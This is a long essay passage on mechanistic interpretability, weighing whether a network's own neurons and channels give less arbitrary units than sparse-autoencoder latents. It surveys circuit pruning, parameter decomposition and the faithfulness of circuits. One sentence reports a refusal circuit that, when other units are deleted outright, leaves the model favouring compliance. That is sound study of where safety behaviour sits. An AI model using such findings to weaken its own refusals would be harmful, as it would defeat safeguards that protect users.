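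The argument so far assumes that the networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that agreement at a late layer spreads back to earlier ones, which would explain where this alignment comes from. The result requires layers without redundant units, and it can fail for a set of weights that random choice would almost never produce. Training does not choose weights at random, so whether it avoids that set is an open question.

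Measurements suggest that the exact theorem describes an ideal case that real classifiers do not fully meet. Yamins and Nayebi cite an experiment in which image classifiers trained from different seeds were close to weakly aligned before each nonlinearity and much less so after it. If the neurons had matched one for one, up to positive multiples, a linear map that fitted well before the ReLU should have fitted well after it. Negative multiples, which the theorem allows, could explain some of the drop. Unless they account for it, the networks must contain many neurons that do not match.

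For transformers, the theory predicts matching neurons in the feed-forward layers and matching heads in attention. It predicts no matching axes in the residual stream, where no elementwise nonlinearity acts. De Varda and colleagues found their small effect in the residual stream, so something the theory leaves out must cause it. Their results also don't show whether feed-forward neurons recur, and the case for an architectural basis is strongest for those neurons.

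### From reproducible units to the designer's choices

If two networks with the same design but different random seeds arrive at the same units, this shows only that the design gives reproducible units. The designer's settings could still have determined which units those are. Agreement between networks with different designs is harder to explain this way.

De Varda and colleagues compared two seeds of Pythia-160M with each other, and also compared models with different widths, depths and mechanisms. The two seeds had a native score of 0.30, higher than any other pair, but a random rotation lowered their score by about as much as it lowered the others. Their extra agreement therefore lies mostly in how the models arrange sentences relative to each other, which a rotation preserves. The agreement specific to individual channels was no greater between the two seeds than between the differently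 designed models. If the designer's settings determined which channels recur, the two seeds should have shown more of this channel-specific agreement.

This is weak evidence against the relocation objection. The advantage is small everywhere, so a difference between designs would be hard to see. The models also all contain operations that treat coordinates separately, and most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimiser. These shared engineering choices, rather than the shared task, could produce the shared axes. Training pairs of models with an optimiser that has no preferred axes would help to separate the two explanations, since any agreement caused by Adam should then disappear.

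All the networks in these experiments were dense, and none was designed to be read directly. Weight sparsity could change the result in either direction. It gives residual and attention channels a status they lack in a dense model, so they might recur across networks as readily as neurons. But it also works best in very wide models, which may allow more ways to arrange the same connections. Yamins and Nayebi's ReLU argument does not carry over directly to the AbsTopK function in Gao and colleagues' models, because AbsTopK keeps or drops a unit depending on the values of the others.

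The most direct version of the test would be to train weight-sparse models from several seeds at several widths and match their neurons. If the gap between native and rotated scores were the same for models of different widths as for models of the same width, the designer's choice of width would matter little to which units appear. A gap that was large between models of the same width but vanished between models of different widths would be the best evidence for the relocation objection.

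Such a test would need to account for units that split. In the example of the two dogs and the cat, widening the network split "dog" into "Labrador" and "poodle". If each breed appears in a tenth of the inputs, "dog" and "Labrador" have a correlation of only 0.67. The matching score would fall even though the wide network had only divided the same category more finely. To distinguish this from a real change of units, an experimenter could check whether the sum of two or three neurons in the wide network reproduces one neuron in the narrow network. The sum of "Labrador" and "poodle" would have a correlation of exactly 1 with "dog".

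## Does it settle the matter that the model computes with its own units?

Suppose somebody trained those weight-sparse models at different widths and found that the networks had few neurons in common. A defender of the architectural basis could accept this result without changing their position. On this view, an explanation only has to be true of the network it describes, and each network does compute its output from its own neurons.

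### Two arguments in the reply

One argument is about exactness. Anyone who has a network's weights and the values of its units can calculate its output with no error beyond rounding. An SAE only approximates the activations it describes, so

$$x = \hat{x} + e,$$

where $e$ is a remainder that no latent accounts for. The remainder can matter a great deal. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, cite an earlier experiment that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents. The patched model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training compute. An account of those latents is an account of a noticeably worse model than the one people use.

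The other argument against the relocation objection, on which the two sets of units are equally arbitrary, is counterfactual. Choosing another width would produce a different model with its own correct description, whereas choosing another dictionary size would only redescribe the same model. So the designer's choice, unlike the analyst's, explains why the units exist and not just why someone listed them. Similarly, an architect could have given a house four rooms instead of five, but a plan with five rooms isn't arbitrary if the house has five.

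### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) give the reply some further support in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish features of the activations, which help describe the statistical pattern of a layer's activity, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. They argue that a method that looks at one layer's activations in isolation will probably find the first kind, because activations carry structure that comes from the data and that the model does not use.

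In one example, a model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated, but every data point lies on a complicated curve. Suppose the curve is a circle and the model computes $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(y)$. An SAE could assign each latent to a short arc of the circle and reconstruct the activations well. The latents would be easy to label, even though nothing in the model depends on the circle. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), automated interpretability scores for SAE latents don't separate trained models from random ones. A random transformer has learned nothing, so a good score on its latents can't be evidence of a learned mechanism.

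Chughtai and Bushnaq don't side with the architectural basis, even though the model's two neurons would be the same whatever the shape of the data. Their definition of activation space interpretability includes looking at individual neurons. When commenters defended SAEs by saying that the right features are in there somewhere, only broken down differently, one of the two researchers replied that the same is true of the network's standard basis. That basis represents the activations with no reconstruction error, but the model's features still have to be found.

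Some commenters doubted that the distinction matters so much. One argued that if an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle" where the model uses "red", an analyst can add the two latents' effects to recover the effect of "red". That is reasonable if the goal is to know which concepts are present, but it doesn't help explain how the model combines them, since the analyst must already know which latents to add.

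### Exact units that explain little

Chughtai and Bushnaq also describe a layer of ten ReLU neurons that approximates $x^2$. Three neurons are enough to show the difficulty:

$$f_3(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2).$$

This network outputs 0, 1, 4 and 9 when $x$ is 0, 1, 2 and 3, and its output is linear in between. A person labelling the neurons would write "above 0", "above 1" and "above 2". These labels are correct, but none mentions squaring, because the next layer receives only the weighted sum.

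A designer with a larger budget might use six neurons:

$$f_6(x) = \tfrac12\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12) + \text{ReLU}(x-1) + \text{ReLU}(x-\tfrac32) + \text{ReLU}(x-2) + \text{ReLU}(x-\tfrac52).$$

This network also gives the correct square at half-integers, so its largest error between 0 and 3 falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. It has twice as many units, but the most useful description is still that it squares its input. Here the objector seems to be right. The width determined the number of pieces, and although the pieces are exact, they don't explain what the network does.

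The defender can fairly answer that neither network squares its input. When $x$ is 4, the first outputs 14 and the second 14.5, while squaring would give 16. A reader could predict both outputs correctly from the neurons but not from the summary. So the neurons are worth including in an explanation, especially for inputs unlike the training data, though they don't show what the network's parts are for.

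Real layers could be much worse. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 functions, using ten neurons for each, so the average neuron would take part in 20 functions.

Exactness is also too easy to get. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that reproduces a network perfectly but is worthless, because it is only a lookup table. It has a separate set of weights for each input, which gives the right output on that input alone, and one more set that is never used but makes all the sets sum to the network's real weights. An analyst can likewise make any SAE exact by counting the remainder $e$ as one more unit, though nobody can interpret that unit.

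Every dense network computes exactly with its neurons, even when they are polysemantic. If exactness were enough to make units explanatory, there would be no reason to build weight-sparse transformers. Gao and colleagues' nodes are better units than a dense model's because a person can say what many of them do, and showing this takes evidence beyond the fact that the model computes with them.

### Which level counts as the computation

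"What the model actually computes with" is also vague, because it could refer to several levels of description. A chip stores each activation as a string of bits and multiplies large matrices in small blocks called tiles. Bits and tiles are at least as real as neurons, but mentioning them wouldn't improve an account of how a model closes a quotation mark. The model also computes with whole layers. The reply is therefore incomplete without a level of description and a reason for choosing it.

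The best available reason to treat neurons as part of the calculation itself, and tiles as only one way of carrying it out, is that the choice of tiles is idle, meaning it doesn't affect the outputs. An engineer can change the tile size, or move the model to another chip, and the outputs stay the same apart from rounding, but rotating the ReLU neurons would change them.

Not everything with a name in the architecture passes that test. The value channels of an ordinary transformer fail it, since any invertible change of basis leaves the output unchanged. The channels in Gao and colleagues' models do better because AbsTopK acts on them directly. Sparse weights alone would not have been enough, since a rotation could fill in a finished model's zeros without changing any output. The original channels would still give a shorter description, but an analyst can give the same kind of reason for an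 SAE.

The counterfactual argument also has a gap here. Switching from neurons to SAE latents leaves the model unchanged, but so does switching from latents to neurons, or from neurons to attention heads or single weights. Explaining a model by its neurons is therefore also a choice about description. Once an analyst makes that choice, the model determines the list of units, whereas an SAE's settings would help determine the list of latents. The counterfactual argument doesn't support the choice of neurons. The elementwise nonlinearity gives it some support because it makes the neurons' axes special, though it can't guarantee that each mechanism lies along one of them.

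### Mechanisms spread over many neurons

Researchers who read a network's raw weights make a similar assumption. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that they assume a decomposition aligned with the unit basis of parameter space, the space in which one vector lists all the network's weights. They could instead look for mechanisms as other vectors in that space. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) motivates this search by noting that if gradient descent writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

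The method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), searches for vectors that sum to the network's weights. Each vector must be simple, and only a few should be needed on any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each vector contributed to an output, keeps the $k$ vectors with the largest contributions, and trains them to reproduce the output. The analyst has to choose $k$, as with a TopK SAE.

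Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, get rid of $k$. Their method, SPD, works like this:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$. Piece $c$ reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. For each input, use small auxiliary networks to predict how important each piece is, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1.
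3. Multiply each piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1. A piece with $g_c = 1$ stays as it is, and one with $g_c = 0$ can be anywhere between absent and fully present.
4. Train the pieces and the predictions so that the pieces sum to the original weights, the network's output survives the random changes, and the importances are as low as possible.

The researchers tried SPD on a small network whose 50 neurons had to compute 100 functions of the form $y_i = x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$, one for each input. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 pieces. Each piece handled one function through several neurons, with almost the same weights as the original network. A list of neurons would have had only 50 entries for the 100 functions. This is a toy network with a known answer, but it is a clear case where the architectural units are exact and the mechanisms don't align with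 them.

The new units still depend on settings the analyst chooses. SPD has five, besides those of its optimiser: the weights on three parts of the loss, the exponent in the penalty on importance, and the number of random samples at each step. When the penalty on importance was too low, many pieces became important for a single input. When it was too high, the matrix leading out of the neurons split into roughly one piece per function, and the reconstruction got worse. With a suitable penalty, that matrix split into 50 pieces that acted together as one block. APD had split the same matrix into 100 components, and Bushnaq and colleagues think this happened because $k$ was badly chosen.

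Their 2026 method, VPD, improves on this by adding adversarial changes, which the training process picks to disrupt the output as much as possible. It also scales to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, one, two and four times the usual number of available pieces. Each run used about 6,500 to 7,000 of them, counting any piece active at least once in a million tokens. Transcoders trained on the same model used more latents whenever more were available.

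The difference comes from the requirement that the output stay correct with any combination of unimportant pieces present. Suppose the method split one real mechanism into many specialised copies and marked only one as important on each input. The random and adversarial changes would often switch on the other copies, making the output wrong. Once the dictionary is large enough, its size therefore matters very little.

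Sparsity still matters. Bushnaq and colleagues call the weight on the importance penalty one of the most sensitive settings, and say they lack a principled measure of how simple a piece is. The decomposition is also inexact. All the pieces together predict text almost as well as the original model, with a loss of 2.72 against 2.71, but the loss rises to 2.94 when only the pieces with nonzero importance on each input are used. The other pieces also affect predictions more than the method allows. After 20 steps of searching for their most damaging combination, the model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure called KL divergence, and after 320 steps they differed by 40.

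In this model, most of the query and key pieces are spread across several attention heads. One pair of pieces directs attention to recent tokens, most strongly in one head but also in others. Removing the query piece of that pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece had little effect. Someone who treated each head as a separate mechanism would describe this one behaviour as several.

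A defender of the architectural route can reply that all of these networks are dense. The route involves training a network so that its mechanisms line up with neurons and channels, and it doesn't require that they line up in every network. This position is reasonable, and it could be tested by running SPD or VPD on a weight-sparse transformer. If the method mostly returned single neurons and their connections, two very different approaches would yield the same units. If the pieces still spread over many neurons, the claim that the model computes with its neurons would be true but not very informative.

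### How well ordinary neurons do

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the neurons of large dense models. It compares neurons with SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, on four tasks in which a verb has to agree with its subject. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" instead of "has".

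For each task, the researchers took 300 pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects, estimated how much each unit affected the choice of verb, and kept the top units as the circuit. They tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. Let $m$ be the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. To measure faithfulness, they set every unit outside the circuit $C$ to its average value and calculated

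$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the units at their averages. If the gap is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything averaged and 4.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, averages the circuit and leaves everything else intact. It should be close to 0, since the rest of the model shouldn't be able to do the task.

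Circuits made of feed-forward neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the same layers' output channels. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the neurons have a privileged basis and the outputs don't. The layers also have different numbers of neurons and output channels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the nonlinearity, but the size of the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that neurons are just another set of axes.

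Neurons also did about as well as SAE latents. Roughly 200 of them, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. When each unit's effect was estimated with an older method called integrated gradients, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents, but a newer method called RelP removed this difference. The SAE circuits could include the remainder $e$ as a unit, so the comparison didn't penalize SAEs for being inexact. Results on two Gemma 2 models were similar, and SAE width had little effect on circuit size in those models.

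In another experiment, the researchers asked Llama for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They used RelP to identify 257 neurons, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, changing just one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

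These results remove a weakness in the reply. If circuits of neurons had needed to be 100 times larger than circuits of SAE latents, the exactness of neurons would have seemed to matter little. But a small circuit shows only that few units carry an effect, not that each unit has one meaning. One neuron in the agreement circuits responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. A neuron with several meanings can also seem to have just one if the task is so narrow that the others never come up. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

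### Connections that do harm

Even when everyone agrees on the units, some of what a model computes isn't part of any useful algorithm. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 256 residual channels and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They multiplied its matrices together to get virtual weights, each of which gives the direct effect of one unit on another. The units were input tokens, positions, next-token scores and transcoder latents, used in place of the feed-forward neurons.

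When the model reads "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", it should predict "E". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to the next-token scores raises the score of "utions". The token "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight affects the predictions, it makes them worse. Turner and colleagues call such weights interference weights, a term that also covers weights with no relevant effect.

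The direct path from tokens to scores has about 16.8 million virtual weights (4,096 × 4,096), but only about 2.1 million real parameters produce them. Training therefore can't set each virtual weight separately, and useful connections bring unwanted ones with them. A bad choice of basis isn't the cause, because nobody disputes using tokens and scores as units.

This counts against treating "the model really computes it" as the end of the matter. The push towards "utions" is there in the arithmetic, but it isn't something the model learned about words. To sort the virtual weights, Turner and colleagues had to add two measures. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness is how much worse the predictions get without it. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01.

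What remained was still far too much to read. The model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights, and nearly half of those in a random sample were helpful on average. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or 45 million. The model's arithmetic doesn't determine how much to keep.

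The defender's best answer is that virtual weights are products of matrices, so no one can delete just one by editing the model's parameters. A designer can also train a weight-sparse model, which should have less interference because each unit has few connections, and a connection that does little takes up a place that training could use for a better one. However, Turner and colleagues studied a dense model and didn't measure interference in a sparse one.

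### Which kind of arbitrariness the reply removes

For units that a nonlinearity acts on, the reply succeeds against the charge that an architectural basis rests on an idle choice, meaning one that doesn't affect what the network does. The designer's settings for these units change what the network does, as the outputs of 14 and 14.5 in the squaring example show, while an SAE's settings don't. If "arbitrary" means idle, then the two routes are not equally arbitrary, and the relocation objection is wrong on that point. The reply fails for channels with only linear operations around them, even if "arbitrary" means idle.

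The fact that a model computes with its own units doesn't make them less arbitrary in the sense of being undetermined. A designer can square the numbers from 0 to 3 exactly with either three neurons or six, so neither the task nor exactness determines which network to use. Someone who wants to know how networks in general square numbers will learn more from what the two networks share than from the neurons of either.

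An architectural basis can also still be arbitrary in the sense of being chosen without a reason. The fact that a network computes with its neurons doesn't justify how many it was given, or give us reason to expect that a person can understand them. Those reasons have to come from evidence like Gao and colleagues' circuit sizes, and an analyst can offer the same kind of evidence for an SAE's settings.

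## How much choice returns when circuits are read off a fixed basis?

An analyst who accepts a network's neurons and channels as its units still has to identify which of them carry out a given behaviour. A weight-sparse transformer has thousands of units, and a circuit may contain only a dozen. The analyst, not the designer, picks out that dozen after training, using a method with its own settings.

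### How pruning finds a circuit

Gao and colleagues find circuits by pruning. They switch off parts of a trained model until little remains beyond what a task needs. Each part, called a node, is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

Each node $i$ has an adjustable number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, which works as an on-off switch for its activation $x_i$:

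$$x_i \;\mapsto\; \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } \tau_i > 0,\\ \bar{x}_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average activation over the training text. Deleting a node fixes its activation at this average for every prompt and every token, so it no longer responds to the input. This is called mean ablation.

The search for a circuit minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + c\,k,$$

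where $k$ is the number of nodes kept and $c$ is the cost of each one. A switch has no useful slope, so the method borrows the slope of a smooth curve to compute gradients. It then adjusts the number of nodes until the loss on the task is exactly 0.15. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 86% would have this loss. Finally, the method rescales and shifts the output scores, a step that Gao and colleagues aren't sure is principled.

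The analyst writes the tasks and chooses the target loss and the ablation. An automatic search sets $c$ and seven other settings, using 256 pruning runs for each model-task pair. Picking nodes by their estimated effect on the loss, instead of learning the switches, gave much larger circuits, so "the smallest circuit" means the smallest one this search found.

### Closing a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value. The query at the last token is roughly constant, so the head always attends to the opening mark.

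Gao and colleagues test their circuits for sufficiency and necessity, which correspond to the faithfulness and completeness that Arora and colleagues measured in dense models. The model can still do the task with only the circuit intact, and replacing the activations of the circuit's own nodes with their averages severely damages performance.

The researchers also spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. They removed leftover nodes by hand and checked their descriptions by changing activations. The string circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges connected to its two neurons and two attention channels, so it doesn't cover everything these units do. Treating the query as constant is also only an approximation outside the task. Fixing it at one value across the training text raised the loss about 18% as much as removing it altogether.

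The best evidence for one of these circuits, the one for nested lists, is a successful prediction about the full, unpruned model. An attention head in the circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text. If the model counts brackets this way, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake. Pruning did not train the circuit to predict it, so the result is hard to explain unless the circuit captures something the model does.

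### Circuits that the model doesn't use

Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiment on a smaller scale. He trained two-layer models on simple stories and pruned them on three language tasks. As in the original experiment, sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one. On one task, however, the difference was smaller, and one of the three sparse models had a circuit no smaller than the dense model's.

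Drori then looked for signs that the circuits were unfaithful, meaning that they did the task differently from the full model. He mostly used zero ablation, which sets deleted nodes to zero, because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. With mean ablation, even matching "he" or "she" to a name took about 100 nodes. One commenter had generally found the opposite in other experiments, so neither replacement value reliably gives smaller circuits.

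One test replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense version. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the correct next word was now "when", and after the same sentence about a man it was "is". There is no reason to expect the full model to do this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, but a small circuit with a low loss doesn't show that the full model performs the task.

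Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes. One node was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names in the pruned one. In another circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. An attention head that focused on the name in the full model spread its attention evenly in a pruned one. This still worked because the remaining value channels were active almost only on names.

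Drori's last test used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. He ran the pruning 100 times on one model, changing only the random starting switches and the order of the data, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender. The full model gave it a mean probability of 0.81 on those prompts, so it can't have relied on the opposite of the second name's gender.

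All 77 circuits describe the same model in the same units. An analyst who ran the pruning once could have published either rule, with a readable diagram to support it. SAEs trained from different seeds have a similar problem, but here the seed changes which units appear in the explanation, not the units themselves.

Drori writes that his results are evidence against the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. They are also less direct evidence against the circuits published by Gao and colleagues, who used mean ablation and larger models. Drori suspects that mean ablation would have given him more faithful circuits.

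### Why two tests aren't enough

Gao and colleagues considered the worry that replacing activations puts a model in an unnatural state. They argued that such a state should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is probably true of a randomly chosen set of nodes, but pruning searches for the rare sets that help, and there are more than $10^{57}$ ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000.

A small invented model shows how a wrong circuit can pass the tests of both sufficiency and necessity. Let $g_1$ be 1 if the first name is female and −1 if it is male, and let $g_2$ be the same for the second name. The model says "her" if the sum of three nodes is positive and "him" if it is negative:

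$$A = g_1, \qquad B = -g_2, \qquad C = g_2.$$

$B$ and $C$ cancel, so the model always follows the first name. Each node averages zero if male and female names are equally common. Now prune on prompts with one name of each gender, where $g_2 = -g_1$:

- Keeping only $A$ gives $g_1$, which is right.
- Keeping only $B$ gives $-g_2 = g_1$, which is also right.
- Removing only $A$ gives $-g_2 + g_2 = 0$, so the model can't choose.
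- Removing only $B$ gives $g_1 + g_2 = 0$, so again it can't choose.

$A$ and $B$ are therefore each sufficient and necessary on these prompts. But when both names have the same gender, $B$ alone always gives the wrong pronoun. Even though the model's nodes and their values are fixed, the sufficiency and necessity tests don't distinguish the right rule from the wrong one.

A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition reported similar cancellations and suggested deleting random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or searching for the subset whose deletion does the most damage, instead of deleting all of them. A faithful circuit should work whichever subset is deleted. The search has to use one subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break a good circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same idea when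 they decompose weights.

In the invented model, $B$ alone fails this test because restoring $C$ brings the sum to zero, and $A$ alone fails for the same reason. $A$ and $B$ together pass on the original prompts, where their sum is $2g_1$ without $C$ and $g_1$ with it. But on same-gender prompts their sum without $C$ is zero. Only a test that includes both kinds of prompt requires the analyst to report all three nodes. The remedy exposes cancellation, but the analyst must still choose the prompts and decide how hard to search for damaging subsets.

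Causal scrubbing is a stricter standard. It requires that a deleted node can take any value it has on ordinary text, not just its average, and that two values with the same supposed meaning can replace each other. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits don't fully meet this standard. Nobody has yet shown whether sparse models keep their roughly sixteenfold advantage in circuit size under a stricter test, and Drori lists testing this as a next step.

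### Explaining one weight at a time

Some of these problems disappear if the analyst doesn't start from a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, tests whether a short Python function can pick out the places in ordinary training text where a single weight matters. To find those places, the method sets the weight to zero and measures how much the next-token predictions change at each position. A language model then writes 100 candidate functions based on the positions that account for 90% of the total change, each shown with eight tokens on either side. The method discards any function that returns true at more than half of all positions.

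Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. Restoring the weight only where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.002, which recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it only where the function is false lowers the loss to 2.009, which recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and $1 - 0.1$, so it is 0.8, and the weight passes the threshold of 0.75. A function that was true at random places could score about 0.5 at best.

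The table shows the percentage of nonzero feed-forward weights that passed. The two story models are Drori's.

| Model | Text used to write the function | One sample of new text | Reliably, over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an ICML workshop version, reported rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The stricter test lowers all the rates but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models, so sparsity seems to make a real difference. About a quarter of the sparse models' weights with large effects passed the stricter test.

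This method changes one weight in an otherwise intact model, so it avoids the main weakness of pruning, which is that a search through combinations of deletions can find one that happens to give the right answer. Zero is also a natural replacement value, since training sets most of these models' weights to zero.

Reading circuits off a fixed basis still involves choices. Replacing the language model that writes the functions changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The kind of function matters too. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, while the best that also used the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. An analyst limited to the simpler functions would have called this weight uninterpretable.

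The explanations are also less complete than a circuit, because they describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes or how it works with other weights. If two weights do the same job, removing either one may change little, so the method could miss both.

Reading weights can also change the description of a neuron. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron that seems to detect numbers. Its nine nonzero input weights respond to different cases, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Another neuron seems to detect verbs of speech, but some of its weights lower its activation on "thought" and "believed". Neurons and weights are both part of the architecture, and the analyst has to decide which to explain.

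### Which choices belong to the basis

Using a weight-sparse model's own units removes some of the choices that an analyst of SAE latents has to make, and leaves others untouched.

| Question | The model's own units | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Which units exist? | Fixed after training | Depends on dictionary size, sparsity rule and seed |
| What about activity that the units miss? | There is none | Analyst drops it or adds it as a unit |
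| Which direct connections exist? | The nonzero weights | Analyst estimates them |
| Which tasks and prompts? | Analyst chooses | Analyst chooses |
| What replaces a deleted unit? | Analyst chooses | Analyst chooses |
| How accurate or small should the circuit be? | Analyst chooses | Analyst chooses |
| How should the search work? | Analyst chooses | Analyst chooses |

The last four rows also apply to ordinary dense networks. On two vision transformers, a new search method in *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found circuits about ten times sparser than those from the best older method, at similar accuracy. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compares search methods on the latents of cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate several layers at once. The better methods gave different results for small circuits but similar results above about 400 latents. The choice of method therefore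 matters most for circuits small enough for people to read, which are the most useful as explanations.

The replacement value can even reverse a conclusion. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a circuit for refusing requests that recovered 85% of the model's refusal behaviour under a mild replacement. When the test deleted the other units outright, the same circuit's output favoured complying. Li and Janson (2024) explain part of the difficulty in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*. If two replacements both remove all of a unit's information but one does more damage, the extra damage must come from the replacement itself rather than the missing information.

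Gao and colleagues found another effect of the choice of ablation. In one of their tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, and the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name. Replacing each deleted activation with its value on the other prompt therefore leaves the name unchanged, so the test doesn't detect the part of the circuit that copies it. With mean ablation, the circuit has to include that part.

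Zhang (2026) tested these choices most systematically in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removing weights from trained vision transformers and searching for circuits with learned switches like those of Gao and colleagues. Two searches that saw the images in the same order found circuits of about the same size, but only 65% of the nodes in either circuit appeared in both. Sorting the images by class instead of shuffling them increased the apparent difference in circuit size between a sparse model and the dense one from 1.5 to 6.1 percentage points of all nodes.

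Zhang also found an equivalent of Drori's nonsense task. Circuits trained on labels could learn to assign images of an unrelated class to the target class, with 92.9% accuracy on new images. Zhang therefore trained the main circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes.

These circuits can still locate much of what a behaviour depends on, even though they are unstable. After removing 70% of a model's weights, Zhang restored some of the removed weights that lay inside the original circuit for one class of image. Over 100 classes, this undid 93% of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. Because the list of nodes in a circuit is unstable, though, it shouldn't count as the one correct list.

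The reply to the relocation objection doesn't cover the last four rows of the table. The reply is that a model computes with its own units and never runs the SAE, but the model never runs the pruned network either. Changing the target loss, the replacement value or the random seed leaves the model unchanged, just as changing an SAE's dictionary size does, so the reply's criticism of SAE choices applies to these choices too.

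Fixed units do make disagreements between circuits easier to settle. When two pruning runs on one model give different circuits, both consist of nodes from the same list, so an analyst can see where they differ and compare each node's activity in the pruned and full models, as Drori did. Two circuits built from different SAE dictionaries may have no units in common, so the analyst must first work out whether they disagree at all.

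## Can any method avoid choosing, and what makes a choice more than arbitrary?

Designers and analysts both pick settings that the data don't determine. For one well-studied version of the problem, a theorem shows that no method can avoid this by finding the right units from the data alone.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Many researchers have tried to train networks to learn disentangled representations, which separate the factors behind the data. If pictures of a toy vary independently in the toy's size and the brightness of the light, a disentangled representation would have one number for each. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the models and the data.

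Their theorem covers any two or more independent factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ whose distribution has a density. For any such factors, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every factor:

$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } z.$$

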